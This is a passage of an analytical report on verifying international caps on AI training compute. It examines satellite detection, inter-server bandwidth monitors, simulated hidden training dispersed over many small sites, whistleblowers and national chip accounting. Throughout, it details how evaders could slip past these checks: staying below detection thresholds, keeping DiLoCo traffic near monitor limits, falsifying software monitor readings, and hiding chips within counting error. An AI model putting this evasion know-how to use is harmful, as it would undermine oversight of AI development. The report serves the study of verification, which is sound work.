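Sites too small for satellites to detect reliably could still exceed the lower caps on training compute. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would draw about a tenth of the power at which satellite detection becomes reliable. It could exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in a month and a cap of 10^25 FLOP in ten months, a wait that a patient government might accept. A site right at the detection threshold could match the training compute of GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, in two months.

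The strictest draft also limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. A site with 100 H100-equivalents would reach that limit in about a month, and its equipment would fit in one container.

Dispersal matters more for the higher caps. A single site at the floor would need eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, by which time its chips would be badly out of date. To do it in 100 days, a state would need about thirty such sites training one model, not counting any loss from dispersal. Together, the sites would need 300,000 H100-equivalents, which few low-capability states could obtain.

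*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that many agreements could be verified without speculative advances in technology, even under pessimistic assumptions. Koopmanschap and Barten list it among the proposals that leave the compute threshold open. Whether undeclared sites can be detected depends largely on that threshold. A site capable of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days draws about 300 megawatts, while one capable of 10^24 FLOP in the same time draws about 300 kilowatts.

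### Limiting traffic between declared machines

Data traffic is a much better signal when the verifier can measure it inside the data centre. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested whether limiting traffic between servers could prevent a company from training a new model while still allowing it to serve an existing one to users. Copies of a model that answer users' questions do not need to communicate with one another, whereas replicas in standard training must exchange gradients after every batch.

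Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that training a model with 671 billion parameters needs roughly 100,000 times as much communication as inference. Sending and receiving a full set of gradients every 10 seconds takes on the order of 10^11 bytes per second. For inference, a group of 72 chips that each process 10,000 tokens per second, at 2 bytes per token, needs about 1.4 million bytes per second to receive questions and send answers.

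Their experiment, published in July 2026, used four Nvidia A100 chips in two servers. A program on each server recorded the traffic between them and could raise an alert when it exceeded 1 megabyte per second (MB/s). The results for several kinds of work were as follows:

| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Standard training, 8-billion-parameter model | 2,000–3,000 MB/s, over 10 terabytes in total |
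| DiLoCo, same model, 500 inner steps | spikes of 150–200 MB/s, about 100 gigabytes in total |
| Answering text questions | about 0.01 MB/s |
| Generating images | peaks of about 0.7 MB/s |

DiLoCo cut total traffic about a hundredfold, but its spikes were still at least 150 times the monitor's limit, so the monitor flagged it. Generating images came close to the limit without exceeding it. Loading a model onto the servers exceeded the limit, so a working system would need an exception for model loading.

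A hard limit of 1 MB/s would make standard training impractical but might only delay a small DiLoCo run. At that rate, the 10 terabytes of the standard run would take nearly four months to send, and the 100 gigabytes of the DiLoCo run would take about 28 hours. Even with the limit, the verifier would still need somebody to notice the unusual traffic.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin call the method promising but list serious weaknesses. The monitor was software on the owner's machines, so the owner could easily falsify its readings. It took a reading only every 15 seconds and did not cover every network connection. The experiment used four chips and small models, while a commercial cluster may spread one copy of a model over dozens of chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested only a basic version of DiLoCo, without sparse updates, and warn that better methods might stay below the limit.

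Reinforcement learning is another gap, because most of its computation looks like ordinary use of a model. The limit also doesn't prevent training within a group of chips that it leaves connected. A group of 72 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed could perform about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP in 100 days, roughly half the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

Some of these weaknesses may have remedies at a declared site. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point to a separate prototype that limits bandwidth with dedicated networking hardware instead of software on the servers. Baker and colleagues propose cameras to detect tampering with the chips or the monitoring equipment. They also suggest adapting the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of having inspectors check a facility's design. In a data centre, this could reveal hidden rooms with space for an undeclared cluster.

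All these measures require the verifier to know where the machines are and have access to them. Someone has to install the monitor and confirm that it covers every link, which nobody can do at an undeclared site. Bandwidth limits could still make it harder for a state to divert declared chips to secret training, so that it would need additional chips. But the limits would not help the verifier find where those additional chips were running.

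## Simulated hidden runs and the chance of discovery

Nobody has published an attempt to train a large model secretly at many small sites, so estimates of how many sites it would take come from simulation. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) presents the main one. It tests whether somebody could train a large model while keeping every site below the threshold in the strictest draft agreement, which requires owners to register any cluster above 16 H100s. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wrote that agreement and advocates an international halt to the development of superhuman AI.

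### The simulated developer

Rahman imagines a well-funded developer who wants to exceed a limit on training without registering any hardware. Each of the developer's sites holds at most 16 H100-equivalents and has a 100 Mbps internet connection with a delay of 100 milliseconds. A governing body searches for the sites using satellite images, heat sensors, electricity records and inspections. The simulation covers only pretraining, which Rahman considers the hardest phase to disperse, and allows 740 days for it.

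The time limit comes from an older argument about how long a training run can sensibly last. If a run takes too long, a shorter run that starts later with better hardware, better software and more money will overtake it. The longest sensible run is

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending (as natural logarithms of the yearly multiples). At recent rates of 1.37, 3 and 3.5 times a year, the limit is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that an agreement would slow the three to 6, 50 and 3 per cent a year, which gives 740 days. A low-capability state that could not buy any more chips would have only software progress to wait for, and its limit would be about 900 days.

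The simulator counts the operations that the chips perform and multiplies them by an efficiency factor, η, to get local-equivalent compute:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

- η_H is the loss from letting replicas drift apart between exchanges. Rahman sets it to 1 − α log₁₀ H, where H is the number of inner steps and α is about 0.05 for a model of 250 billion parameters. With 50 inner steps, the loss is about 8 per cent.
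- η_comp is the loss from compressing the updates. It is 0.99 for 150-fold compression, based on Covenant-72B.
- η_rep is the loss from averaging replicas that have learned from different data. It ranges from 0.15 to 0.90 and is the largest loss in most of the runs.
- η_act is the loss from compressing activations when several sites share one replica. Otherwise it is 1.

A second factor, χ, converts local-equivalent compute into quality-adjusted compute. It lowers the total when the model is too small for the amount of training it receives, because a single cluster could have reached the same quality with less compute and a larger model.

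The table gives the cheapest network the simulator found for each target. The GH200 is an Nvidia chip with the computing speed of an H100 and up to 144 gigabytes of memory. The A100 is an older, slower Nvidia chip. The costs cover chips, servers and networking equipment.

| Local-equivalent compute (FLOP) | Comparable to | Sites | Chips | Efficiency (η) | Quality-adjusted compute (FLOP) | Hardware cost |
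|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10^24 | strictest proposed cap | 2 | 32 H100s | 0.80 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 3.4 × 10^24 | DeepSeek v3 | 7 | 112 GH200s | 0.60 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $6.3 million |
| 1.0 × 10^25 | threshold in the EU's AI Act | 34 | 544 GH200s | 0.37 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| 2.1 × 10^25 | GPT-4 | 101 | 1,616 GH200s | 0.26 | 7.8 × 10^24 | $91 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | 31,250 A100s | 0.15 | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
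| 6.6 × 10^25 | GPT-5 | 2,880 | 46,080 H100s | 0.42 | 1.9 × 10^25 | $2.3 billion |
| 1.0 × 10^26 | threshold in California's SB 53 | 4,706 | 75,296 H100s | 0.39 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

η rises again in the last two rows only because it leaves out idle time. In those networks, two sites share each replica and the replicas synchronise every 3 steps. The totals imply that the chips average less than 3 per cent of their rated speed, compared with 40 per cent in the other rows. They presumably spend most of the 740 days waiting for data.

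### Checking the 34-site network by hand

The 34 sites hold 16 chips each, or 544 in total. A GH200 is rated at 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 8-bit arithmetic, and 740 days is 6.39 × 10^7 seconds. At 40 per cent of rated speed, the chips perform

544 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 6.39 × 10^7 ≈ 2.75 × 10^25 FLOP

Multiplying by 0.37 gives about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP of local-equivalent compute, as in the table. With 16-bit arithmetic, the result would be half as large. Rahman estimates the total cost at $30.7 million, based on $28,000 per chip multiplied by 1.64 for the server and 1.23 for the cluster equipment. The wasted operations would also count toward a cap on training compute, so this network would exceed a cap of 10^25 FLOP after about 270 days.

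At roughly 1 kilowatt per chip, each site draws 16 kilowatts and the whole network about half a megawatt. Even in one building, all 544 chips would use only about a twentieth of the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Dispersal therefore helps this developer avoid registration, but the developer does not need it to stay below the satellite threshold. The same is true of the 101-site network, which draws about 1.6 megawatts. Only the three largest networks would exceed 10 megawatts if housed in one place.

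A state that has already decided to make a false declaration has little reason to respect the registration threshold. If it put the 544 chips in one undeclared building, it would avoid the losses from dispersal and could choose the ideal model size. It would get 2.75 × 10^25 FLOP of quality-adjusted compute for about $31 million, which is more than the 4,706-site network provides for $3.8 billion. Rahman's networks better describe a company hiding from its own government than a state hiding from other states.

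MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a research summary published before the paper, points out that small sites do have one advantage for a state: an evader caught with only one could deny doing anything prohibited. An undeclared cluster of 544 chips, however, would itself be a violation.

The simulation also assumes slower connections than a government could obtain. In Rahman's simulator, a developer with 1 Gbps at each site reaches 10^25 FLOP with 16 sites and $12.9 million of hardware, because the replicas can synchronise every 2 steps instead of every 19. A single cluster would cost about $10 million, so dispersal raises the cost by roughly 30 per cent at 1 Gbps and triples it at 100 Mbps. At 10 Mbps, the developer would need 3,082 sites and $2.8 billion. But Rahman rejects bandwidth caps as a countermeasure, because there are too many broadband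 customers to audit and the caps would have to be far below what households now use.

### Could small sites match a frontier model?

Rahman concludes that dispersed training can exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold and yield models "as capable as current frontier models." The results don't fully support either claim. The largest network reaches 10^26 FLOP, but two of the drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten list cap training at 10^27. The first claim does hold for existing thresholds. However, the European and Californian laws regulate training above their thresholds without banning it, so a developer would break them by failing to report.

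The claim about capability conflicts with the simulation's own quality adjustment. A site with 16 GH200s has 2,304 gigabytes of memory, enough to train a model with about 160 billion parameters. Adding sites lets the network process more text, but the model stays the same size. More text reduces the errors caused by too little training, but not those caused by too few parameters. The 34-site network already trains its model on seven times the ideal amount of text for a model of that size, and the 4,706-site network trains its model on 51 times the ideal amount.

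Quality-adjusted compute therefore rises much more slowly than cost. From 34 sites to 4,706, cost rises about 124-fold and quality-adjusted compute 3.3-fold. Going from 2,880 sites to 4,706 costs another $1.5 billion and adds only 11 per cent to quality-adjusted compute. The curve levels off near 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about the estimated training compute of GPT-4, a 2023 model. The network that the table compares with GPT-4 has little more than a third of GPT-4's compute after the adjustment.

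GPT-5, released in 2025, used about three times as much compute as the best network in the simulation could provide. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes xAI's Grok 4 as the largest run to date and implies that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 24 times the simulated maximum. On the trend that Epoch AI described when it launched its survey of data centres, the largest run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents by the end of a two-year hidden run, compared with 75,296 in the 4,706-site network. An agreement that held other developers back would slow that growth, as Rahman assumes in setting the time limit.

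A shortage of text would lower quality further. Rahman assumes that the developer never has to reuse data and puts the requirement at tens of trillions of tokens for the largest runs, but the table implies about 166 trillion for the 625-site network and 235 trillion for the 4,706-site one. Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training Epoch AI knew in detail, on a little over 30 trillion. A developer who repeated the same text several times would gain less from each pass.

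Rahman argues that the quality adjustment is too harsh on moderately overtrained models, because companies often train a small model for longer than is ideal to make it cheaper to run afterwards. This is a fair point about the 34-site network but hardly applies to a ratio of 51. Better training methods would help a hidden network more. Rahman cites an estimate that these methods become about three times as efficient each year, so a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP with current methods should produce a much better model than GPT-4. Frontier developers have the same methods, so the hidden network would still be behind them, but its model could have capabilities that an agreement was meant to prevent.

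The efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas. According to Rahman, the conclusions extrapolate from these to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many replicas. Splitting a replica across sites adds more uncertainty. With eight sites per replica, a more pessimistic assumption about compressed activations lowers estimated quality-adjusted compute at 2,000 sites by 49 per cent. The formula behind χ comes from training runs of up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and if it is wrong, the hidden model could be better or worse than predicted.

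Rahman treats Covenant-72B as a successful test of the simulator, but that run had no matching single-cluster run. The 1 per cent compression penalty may also be too low for a large network, since Sarfi and colleagues found a much bigger loss when 32 replicas of a small model sent so few of their changes. On the other hand, methods are improving, and most of the simulator's extrapolations assume that performance gets worse beyond the tested range.

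Rahman writes that the networks would exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins even in six months, but in that time each network would do only about a quarter of the work. The 34-site network would reach 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, above the strictest cap but far below 10^25. Only the two largest networks would still pass 10^25.

### Fifteen sites of 10 megawatts

If an agreement set a high cap, a verifier should worry more about a few medium-sized sites than about thousands of small ones. Fifteen 10-megawatt sites would together hold about 150,000 H100-equivalents. With 16-bit arithmetic, each site could perform about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, for a total of about 5 × 10^26, roughly the size of Grok 4's training run. Each site would have hundreds of terabytes of memory, so the developer could choose the ideal model size.

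Fifteen replicas would need about 1.7 times as much compute as one, by the same rule that gives 1.5 times for eight, leaving 3 × 10^26 FLOP of local-equivalent compute. Dedicated cables could remove most of that loss. Epoch AI designed a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The links are fast enough for the sites to average their gradients after every batch, as in one cluster, and the exchanges would lengthen a 100-day run by at most 5 days. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. A company short of electricity could build such a network openly, but for a state trying to hide its training, laying the cables would be another construction project that somebody might notice.

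The fifteen sites need twice as many chips as Rahman's 4,706-site network and, at the same prices, would cost about $7.6 billion instead of $3.8 billion. They would provide about 14 times as much quality-adjusted compute in less than a seventh of the time. Each site would violate a registration threshold of 16 H100s and would be about as large as a site can be before satellites find it reliably.

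A state willing to train for longer could use fewer sites. A single site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, using 8-bit arithmetic and running for Rahman's 740 days, would reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A verifier who assumes that a secret run must finish in a few months will overestimate how many sites the run needs.

### How the number of sites affects discovery

Each additional site gives the verifier another chance to find something. Suppose that the verifier has the same chance, p, of finding any given site during the run, and that finding or missing one site has no effect on the others. With N sites, the chance of finding at least one is

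1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one site is discovered is about 10 per cent for a network of 100 sites and 94 per cent for a network of 2,880. The table applies the formula to Rahman's networks.

| Sites | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.3% | 3% | 29% |
| 101 | 1% | 10% | 64% |
| 625 | 6% | 46% | 99.8% |
| 2,880 | 25% | 94% | nearly 100% |
| 4,706 | 38% | 99% | nearly 100% |

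These values of p are hypothetical, because nobody has measured the chance of finding a hidden site of this size. The result depends almost entirely on p, so a verifier who could not tell whether it was closer to 0.01 or 1 per cent would not know whether a network of 625 sites was likely to stay hidden.

Nor does p stay the same as sites shrink. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller facilities employ fewer people, have a lower public profile and leave fewer traces. A simple way to allow for this is to write p = a + bs, where s is the number of chips at a site. The term bs covers signs that grow with size, such as electricity use. The term a covers whatever every site needs, such as premises, a connection and people to install the machines. As long as p is small, the chance of discovery depends mainly on

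N × p = aN + bT

where T is the total number of chips. Splitting the same chips among more sites leaves bT unchanged and increases aN. Dispersal also wastes computation, so the developer needs more chips and T rises too. By this reckoning, each extra site makes discovery more likely.

Satellite detection works well above a certain site size and hardly at all far below it, so it does not fit this formula. Splitting a 150-megawatt site into fifteen would greatly reduce the chance that a satellite analyst recognises any of them, even though there are more sites to find. If the analyst still had a 10 per cent chance of recognising each site, the probability of finding at least one would be 79 per cent. A network of 4,706 small sites would face the same overall risk if p, the chance for each site, were about 0.03 per cent, roughly one three-hundredth as high. Discovery may therefore become less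 likely as sites shrink from large to medium, then more likely again as they shrink from medium to tiny.

A longer run exposes each site to discovery for longer, which Rahman expects to push evaders towards shorter runs. But a shorter run needs more sites. If every site faces the same risk each month, the total risk depends on the number of sites multiplied by the number of months. Efficiency falls as replicas are added, so finishing four times sooner takes more than four times as many sites and increases the total risk. Rahman concludes that some evaders, including those training the most capable models, would probably choose long runs.

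Monitoring internet traffic is unlikely to raise p much. *The Closing Window* suggests that internet providers could look for patterns typical of dispersed training but accepts that competent adversaries might defeat this. Rahman rates the method's effectiveness as very low. Most traffic is encrypted. A site in a run above 10^25 FLOP would also need less than 40 Mbps, while the average American connection provides 310 Mbps for downloads and 57 Mbps for uploads.

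### Why the sites are not independent

The formula treats the chance of discovery at each site as independent, but one organisation would buy the chips, hire the staff and set the security rules for all of them. Suppose a verifier thinks a state's security is equally likely to be excellent, so that p is zero, or mediocre, so that p is 0.2 per cent. The average is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of finding at least one of 2,880 sites falls from 94 per cent to about 50, because in half of the cases no site would be found, however many there were. With 100 sites, the chance falls only from 9.5 to 9.1 per cent. Shared security therefore matters most for large networks, which seem almost certain to be discovered under the simple formula.

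Shared dependence can also help the verifier. A leaked budget or a traced shipment could expose the whole operation at once, and the formula does not include this possibility. Rahman considers financial and procurement intelligence well suited to this problem because the larger networks require hundreds of millions or billions of dollars of hardware. Rahman claims that purchases on that scale are easy to detect when private companies make them in market economies, but does not claim the same about governments. A purchase of $31 million would be much less conspicuous.

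### Staff as possible whistleblowers

Even if a site's heat and electricity use attract no attention, people can still report it. Rahman argues that dispersal increases the risk of a report because installing and maintaining hundreds or thousands of sites takes a much larger workforce than running one cluster, and any worker might talk. In the earlier summary, MIRI calls continued secrecy "highly unlikely," saying that technicians would have to visit each of "tens of thousands of nodes" and that nobody could guarantee they would all stay silent. The networks in the later paper have only 2 to 4,706 sites, so the argument is weaker than it appears in the summary.

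Hardware failures give a rough idea of how much maintenance the networks would need. Rahman cites Meta's training of Llama 3.1-405B, in which 16,384 H100s had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, or one for every 50,000 hours of chip use. At that rate, the 34-site network would have about 190 failures in 740 days, or five or six per site, which a handful of technicians could deal with. The 4,706-site network would have about 27,000 if its chips ran all the time, or 36 a day, which would require a permanent workforce travelling around the country. Some failures need only a restart, so there would be fewer visits than failures.

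Other evidence suggests that large runs need people nearby. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea and identifies hands-on maintenance as the main obstacle. Underground sites would be much easier to maintain and their construction easier to hide, though they might be easier to detect once built.

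Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, developed a mathematical model of how secrets fail as more people share them and estimated its parameters from known scandals. A later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, gives the general form. If each of N people has a small chance p of revealing the secret in a year, the yearly rate of exposure is

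Φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With a constant number of people, the chance of exposure within t years is 1 − e^(−Φt). If each person has a 0.01 per cent chance of talking in a year, a secret shared by 50 people has a 1 per cent chance of exposure over two years, and one shared by 1,000 people has a 17 per cent chance.

The model assumes that each person leaks independently and that the risk does not change with time. Both assumptions are doubtful for a state project. Colleagues share fears and grievances, and one person's arrest may silence the others or provoke them to speak. A leak rate estimated from known scandals may also be too high, because the data exclude secrets that nobody revealed. Technicians can report a training run only if they recognise it as one, and many of those who wire or cool a site would not know what the machines were for.

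*Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea that a conspiracy is "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain much by revealing it. An authoritarian government can raise the penalty for leaking for its entire staff at once, which is another reason to doubt that each person's chance of leaking is independent. Severe penalties do not always prevent leaks, however. Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance programmes despite having seen how severely Chelsea Manning was punished.

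Rahman rates the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as high against private evaders but low against states, because a programme in one country cannot easily reach insiders in another. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties and protects them from retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards to people who report illegal chip exports. Rahman would extend the idea to people who report unauthorised training.

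An informant on a state project would need a foreign body to report to and a safe way to reach it. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure, anonymous channels for reporting secret AI projects, and interviews with researchers and people close to them. It also suggests that world leaders publicly declare that taking part in a covert project is a serious offence, even when a superior orders it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes whistleblower protections as easy to introduce because they need no new technology. Given their low rating against states, a verifier should value them mainly as an inexpensive addition to other methods.

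A lack of reports is strong evidence only against large networks. Suppose the verifier initially puts the probability that a network exists at 10 per cent, and has a 0.1 per cent chance of learning about each site over two years, independently of the others. Two years without a report would lower the probability to about 0.6 per cent for a 2,880-site network, but only to 9.1 per cent for a 100-site network.

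### What finding one site proves

The formula gives the chance of finding at least one site, but Rahman warns that a regulator who finds one may be unable to prove that it belongs to a dispersed run. Sixteen H100s could just as well belong to a university or a small company, and even under the strictest draft the owner would not have to register them.

If inspectors needed to find two sites to show a pattern, their chance of success would be much lower. With p at 0.1 per cent, the chance of finding at least two is 78 per cent for 2,880 sites but less than 0.5 per cent for 100.

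Inspectors who search the machines as well as count them might find evidence of a larger training run. In networks where every site holds a full replica of the model, they could find a model of 160 billion parameters on a machine that could have supplied only a small part of the computation needed to train it. But the owner could claim to be adapting a published model, which would look similar. Records of exchanges with other sites would be better evidence, and Rahman thinks inspecting even one site could expose the rest of the operation through such records.

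How suspicious a discovered cluster is also depends on how many legitimate clusters the country has. In a hypothetical country with 200 legitimate clusters of this size and 34 hidden ones, a cluster found at random would have about a 15 per cent chance of belonging to the hidden network. In a low-capability state with only ten legitimate clusters and the same 34 hidden ones, the chance would be 77 per cent, so inspectors would have much better reason to investigate further.

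Short-notice inspections are one way to follow up. Rahman cites the 18 inspections a year that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear facilities between 2011 and 2022. At that pace, inspectors could visit about 36 buildings during a two-year run. If they chose these at random from a list of 500 suspect buildings that included a single hidden site, they would have a 7 per cent chance of reaching it. If the list included all 34 sites of a network, the chance of reaching at least one would be about 93 per cent. However, it is difficult to get such small sites onto the list.

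Closing one site would not necessarily stop the training, since newer methods let the remaining sites continue without it. The first inspection would also warn the operators of the other sites. Rahman therefore advises inspectors to coordinate their visits across a suspected network instead of inspecting sites one at a time.

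## Counting a country's chips instead of its sites

Small sites give inspectors little to look for, but the chips inside them had to come from somewhere. In aggregate compute accounting, the verifier adds up all the AI chips that a country has obtained and compares the total with the chips it has declared:

U = I + P − E − R − D

Here I stands for imports, P for domestic production, E for exports, R for retired chips, D for declared holdings and U for the unexplained remainder. Suppose a country has imported 6,000 chips, made none, exported 400 and scrapped 600. It should have 5,000 left. If it declares 4,456, then 544 are unexplained, the same number that Rahman's simulated 34-site network used to reach 10^25 FLOP.

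Spreading the 544 missing chips over 34 buildings or 340 does not change U, because the equation does not include the number of sites. Dispersing a training run makes U larger for the same useful work, because the state needs extra chips to make up for the computation that dispersal wastes. A single cluster could do the 34-site network's useful work with about 200 chips, so dispersal makes U 2.7 times as large. Scher and Thiergart think that searching for data centres might be enough if an agreement covered only those with more than 50,000 chips, but they consider searching less robust than tracking the chips.

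The count must also record each chip's model, because newer chips are faster. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public database, converts chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. A verifier who counted a B200 as one H100 would miss more than half of its computing power.

### Checking each term

Declared holdings are the easiest term to check. A state could keep U at zero by declaring all 5,000 chips and secretly moving 544 of them elsewhere. Inspectors would pick serial numbers at random from the declaration and ask to see those chips. About 26 checks would give them a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one missing chip. If 544 were missing from a declared million, they would need about 5,500 checks. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists chip identifiers among the things to inspect at data centres. It cites nuclear arms inspections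 as a precedent, since inspectors there count warheads on missiles and bombers during a limited number of structured visits.

Inspectors would have to see scrapped chips, or watch their destruction, before accepting that the chips had been retired. Meta attributed about 78 per cent of the 419 interruptions in its Llama 3.1 run to hardware. At that rate, a stock of 5,000 chips would have roughly 670 hardware failures a year. Many of those chips would work again after a restart or repair, but if the state could write them all off on paper, it could explain away 544 hidden chips in about ten months. Claimed exports would need a matching record from the country that received the chips.

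Almost every country makes no AI chips of its own. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. They consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today and probably for some years. Epoch AI estimates that even Huawei, China's main producer, will make less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. For a low-capability state, the calculation therefore starts from imports alone.

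### How accurate the count must be

Counting can detect a prohibited run if the gap the run leaves is larger than the error in the count. With a hypothetical error of 2 per cent, the count could be off by 100 chips in a country with 5,000, so it would detect a gap of 544. In a country with a million chips, it could be off by 20,000, which would hide the same gap. The table also includes Rahman's smallest network, which used 32 chips to pass 10^24 FLOP. The last two columns give the missing chips as a share of the stock, which is the largest error at which the gap would still be detectable.

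| Chips in the country | Error of 2% | Largest tolerable error, 32 missing chips | Largest tolerable error, 544 missing chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 3.2% | 54% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 0.6% | 11% |
| 20,000 | 400 | 0.16% | 2.7% |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 0.003% | 0.05% |

A 2 per cent error exceeds the gap of 544 chips once a country has more than about 27,000 chips. A cautious verifier would want the gap to be at least three times the error, which lowers the limit to about 9,000. Chip counts can therefore settle the question for many low-capability states if the cap is around 10^25 FLOP. They cannot do so under the strictest cap, because 32 chips are fewer than the likely error even in a country with only 5,000.

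In a country with a million chips, a high cap does not solve the problem either. The highest cap in the drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten compare is 10^27 FLOP. The 20,000 chips within the margin of error could perform about that much computation in 740 days, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of their rated speed.

The number of chips that matters will also fall as training methods improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, as in the estimate Rahman cites, about 60 chips could do the work of 544 two years later. In the country with 5,000 chips, a gap of 60 would be smaller than the 2 per cent error.

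A percentage error may exaggerate how hard it is to count the chips in a small country. If the country has 5,000 chips in 625 servers, inspectors can count every chip and bring the error on declared holdings close to zero. The remaining error comes from chips that were never recorded. Their number need not grow with the declared stock, so a country with 1,000 recorded chips could have as many smuggled ones as a country with 20,000.

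The count also needs a starting total, because a state may have acquired chips before the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes into a monitored facility, the search for hidden capacity has to succeed only once, when the state joins. The verifier would reconstruct the starting total from past sales records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft with the strictest cap, provides for collecting such records from chip makers and distributors.

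### What public data can account for

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

These numbers appear to be H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. There may be fewer physical chips, because many newer ones count as two or more H100s. The figure for traced chips is easy to mistake for a world total, because an older Epoch AI estimate put that total at 15.7 million H100-equivalents. The figure is plausible as a subtotal,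 since Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, or about 14.3 million of the 20.2 million.

Epoch AI "traced" chips by dividing each chip maker's total sales among customers, using company statements, spending figures and analysts' estimates, not by following individual chips. For example, it assigns Microsoft 21 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. The results are approximate even for well-documented companies. Epoch AI estimates that Google's own chips come to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

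These data also do not show where the chips are. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that locating them by country is outside the project's scope, and that American companies often build data centres abroad. Chip makers also record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler in a third country. A verifier therefore could not use such data to work out how many chips a country imported.

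Mistakes in compiling them can also be large. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the project had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent, until it corrected the error in April 2026. The excess was equivalent to more than 1,800 networks of 544 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips have no known owner, and use that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit rules out very little, because a million H100-equivalents is about the size of OpenAI's site in Abilene, one of the largest in the world.

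Customs records come closer to a national count. Epoch AI began publishing estimates based on them in October 2026 and found that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes itself. China's share in the ownership data was just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. The two figures cover different periods and measure different things, and the ownership figure excludes smuggled chips. Still, a twofold difference for the second-largest holder suggests that public data are far from accurate to within 2 per cent. A verifier with access to sellers' shipping records and serial numbers should do better, but nobody has published a measurement of how much.

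### Chips that no customs office records

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the smuggling that followed is the best available evidence of how many chips can escape an official count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of the world's stock. The table also includes two earlier estimates that Epoch AI cites, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk.

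| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | to the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | to the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. For the first estimate, it added up the diverted or missing chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations and assumed that investigators had discovered about a quarter of the true volume, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by their typical sales, which gave 700,000. The discovery rate is the weakest number in the first estimate, since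 Epoch AI considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible and bases its central guess partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Smuggling makes a count of China's chips very uncertain. Epoch AI's figures imply that China acquired roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and its own production. Smuggled chips bring the total to between 1.5 and 2.8 million. That range is more than 2,000 times as wide as the gap that a 544-chip network would leave in the count.

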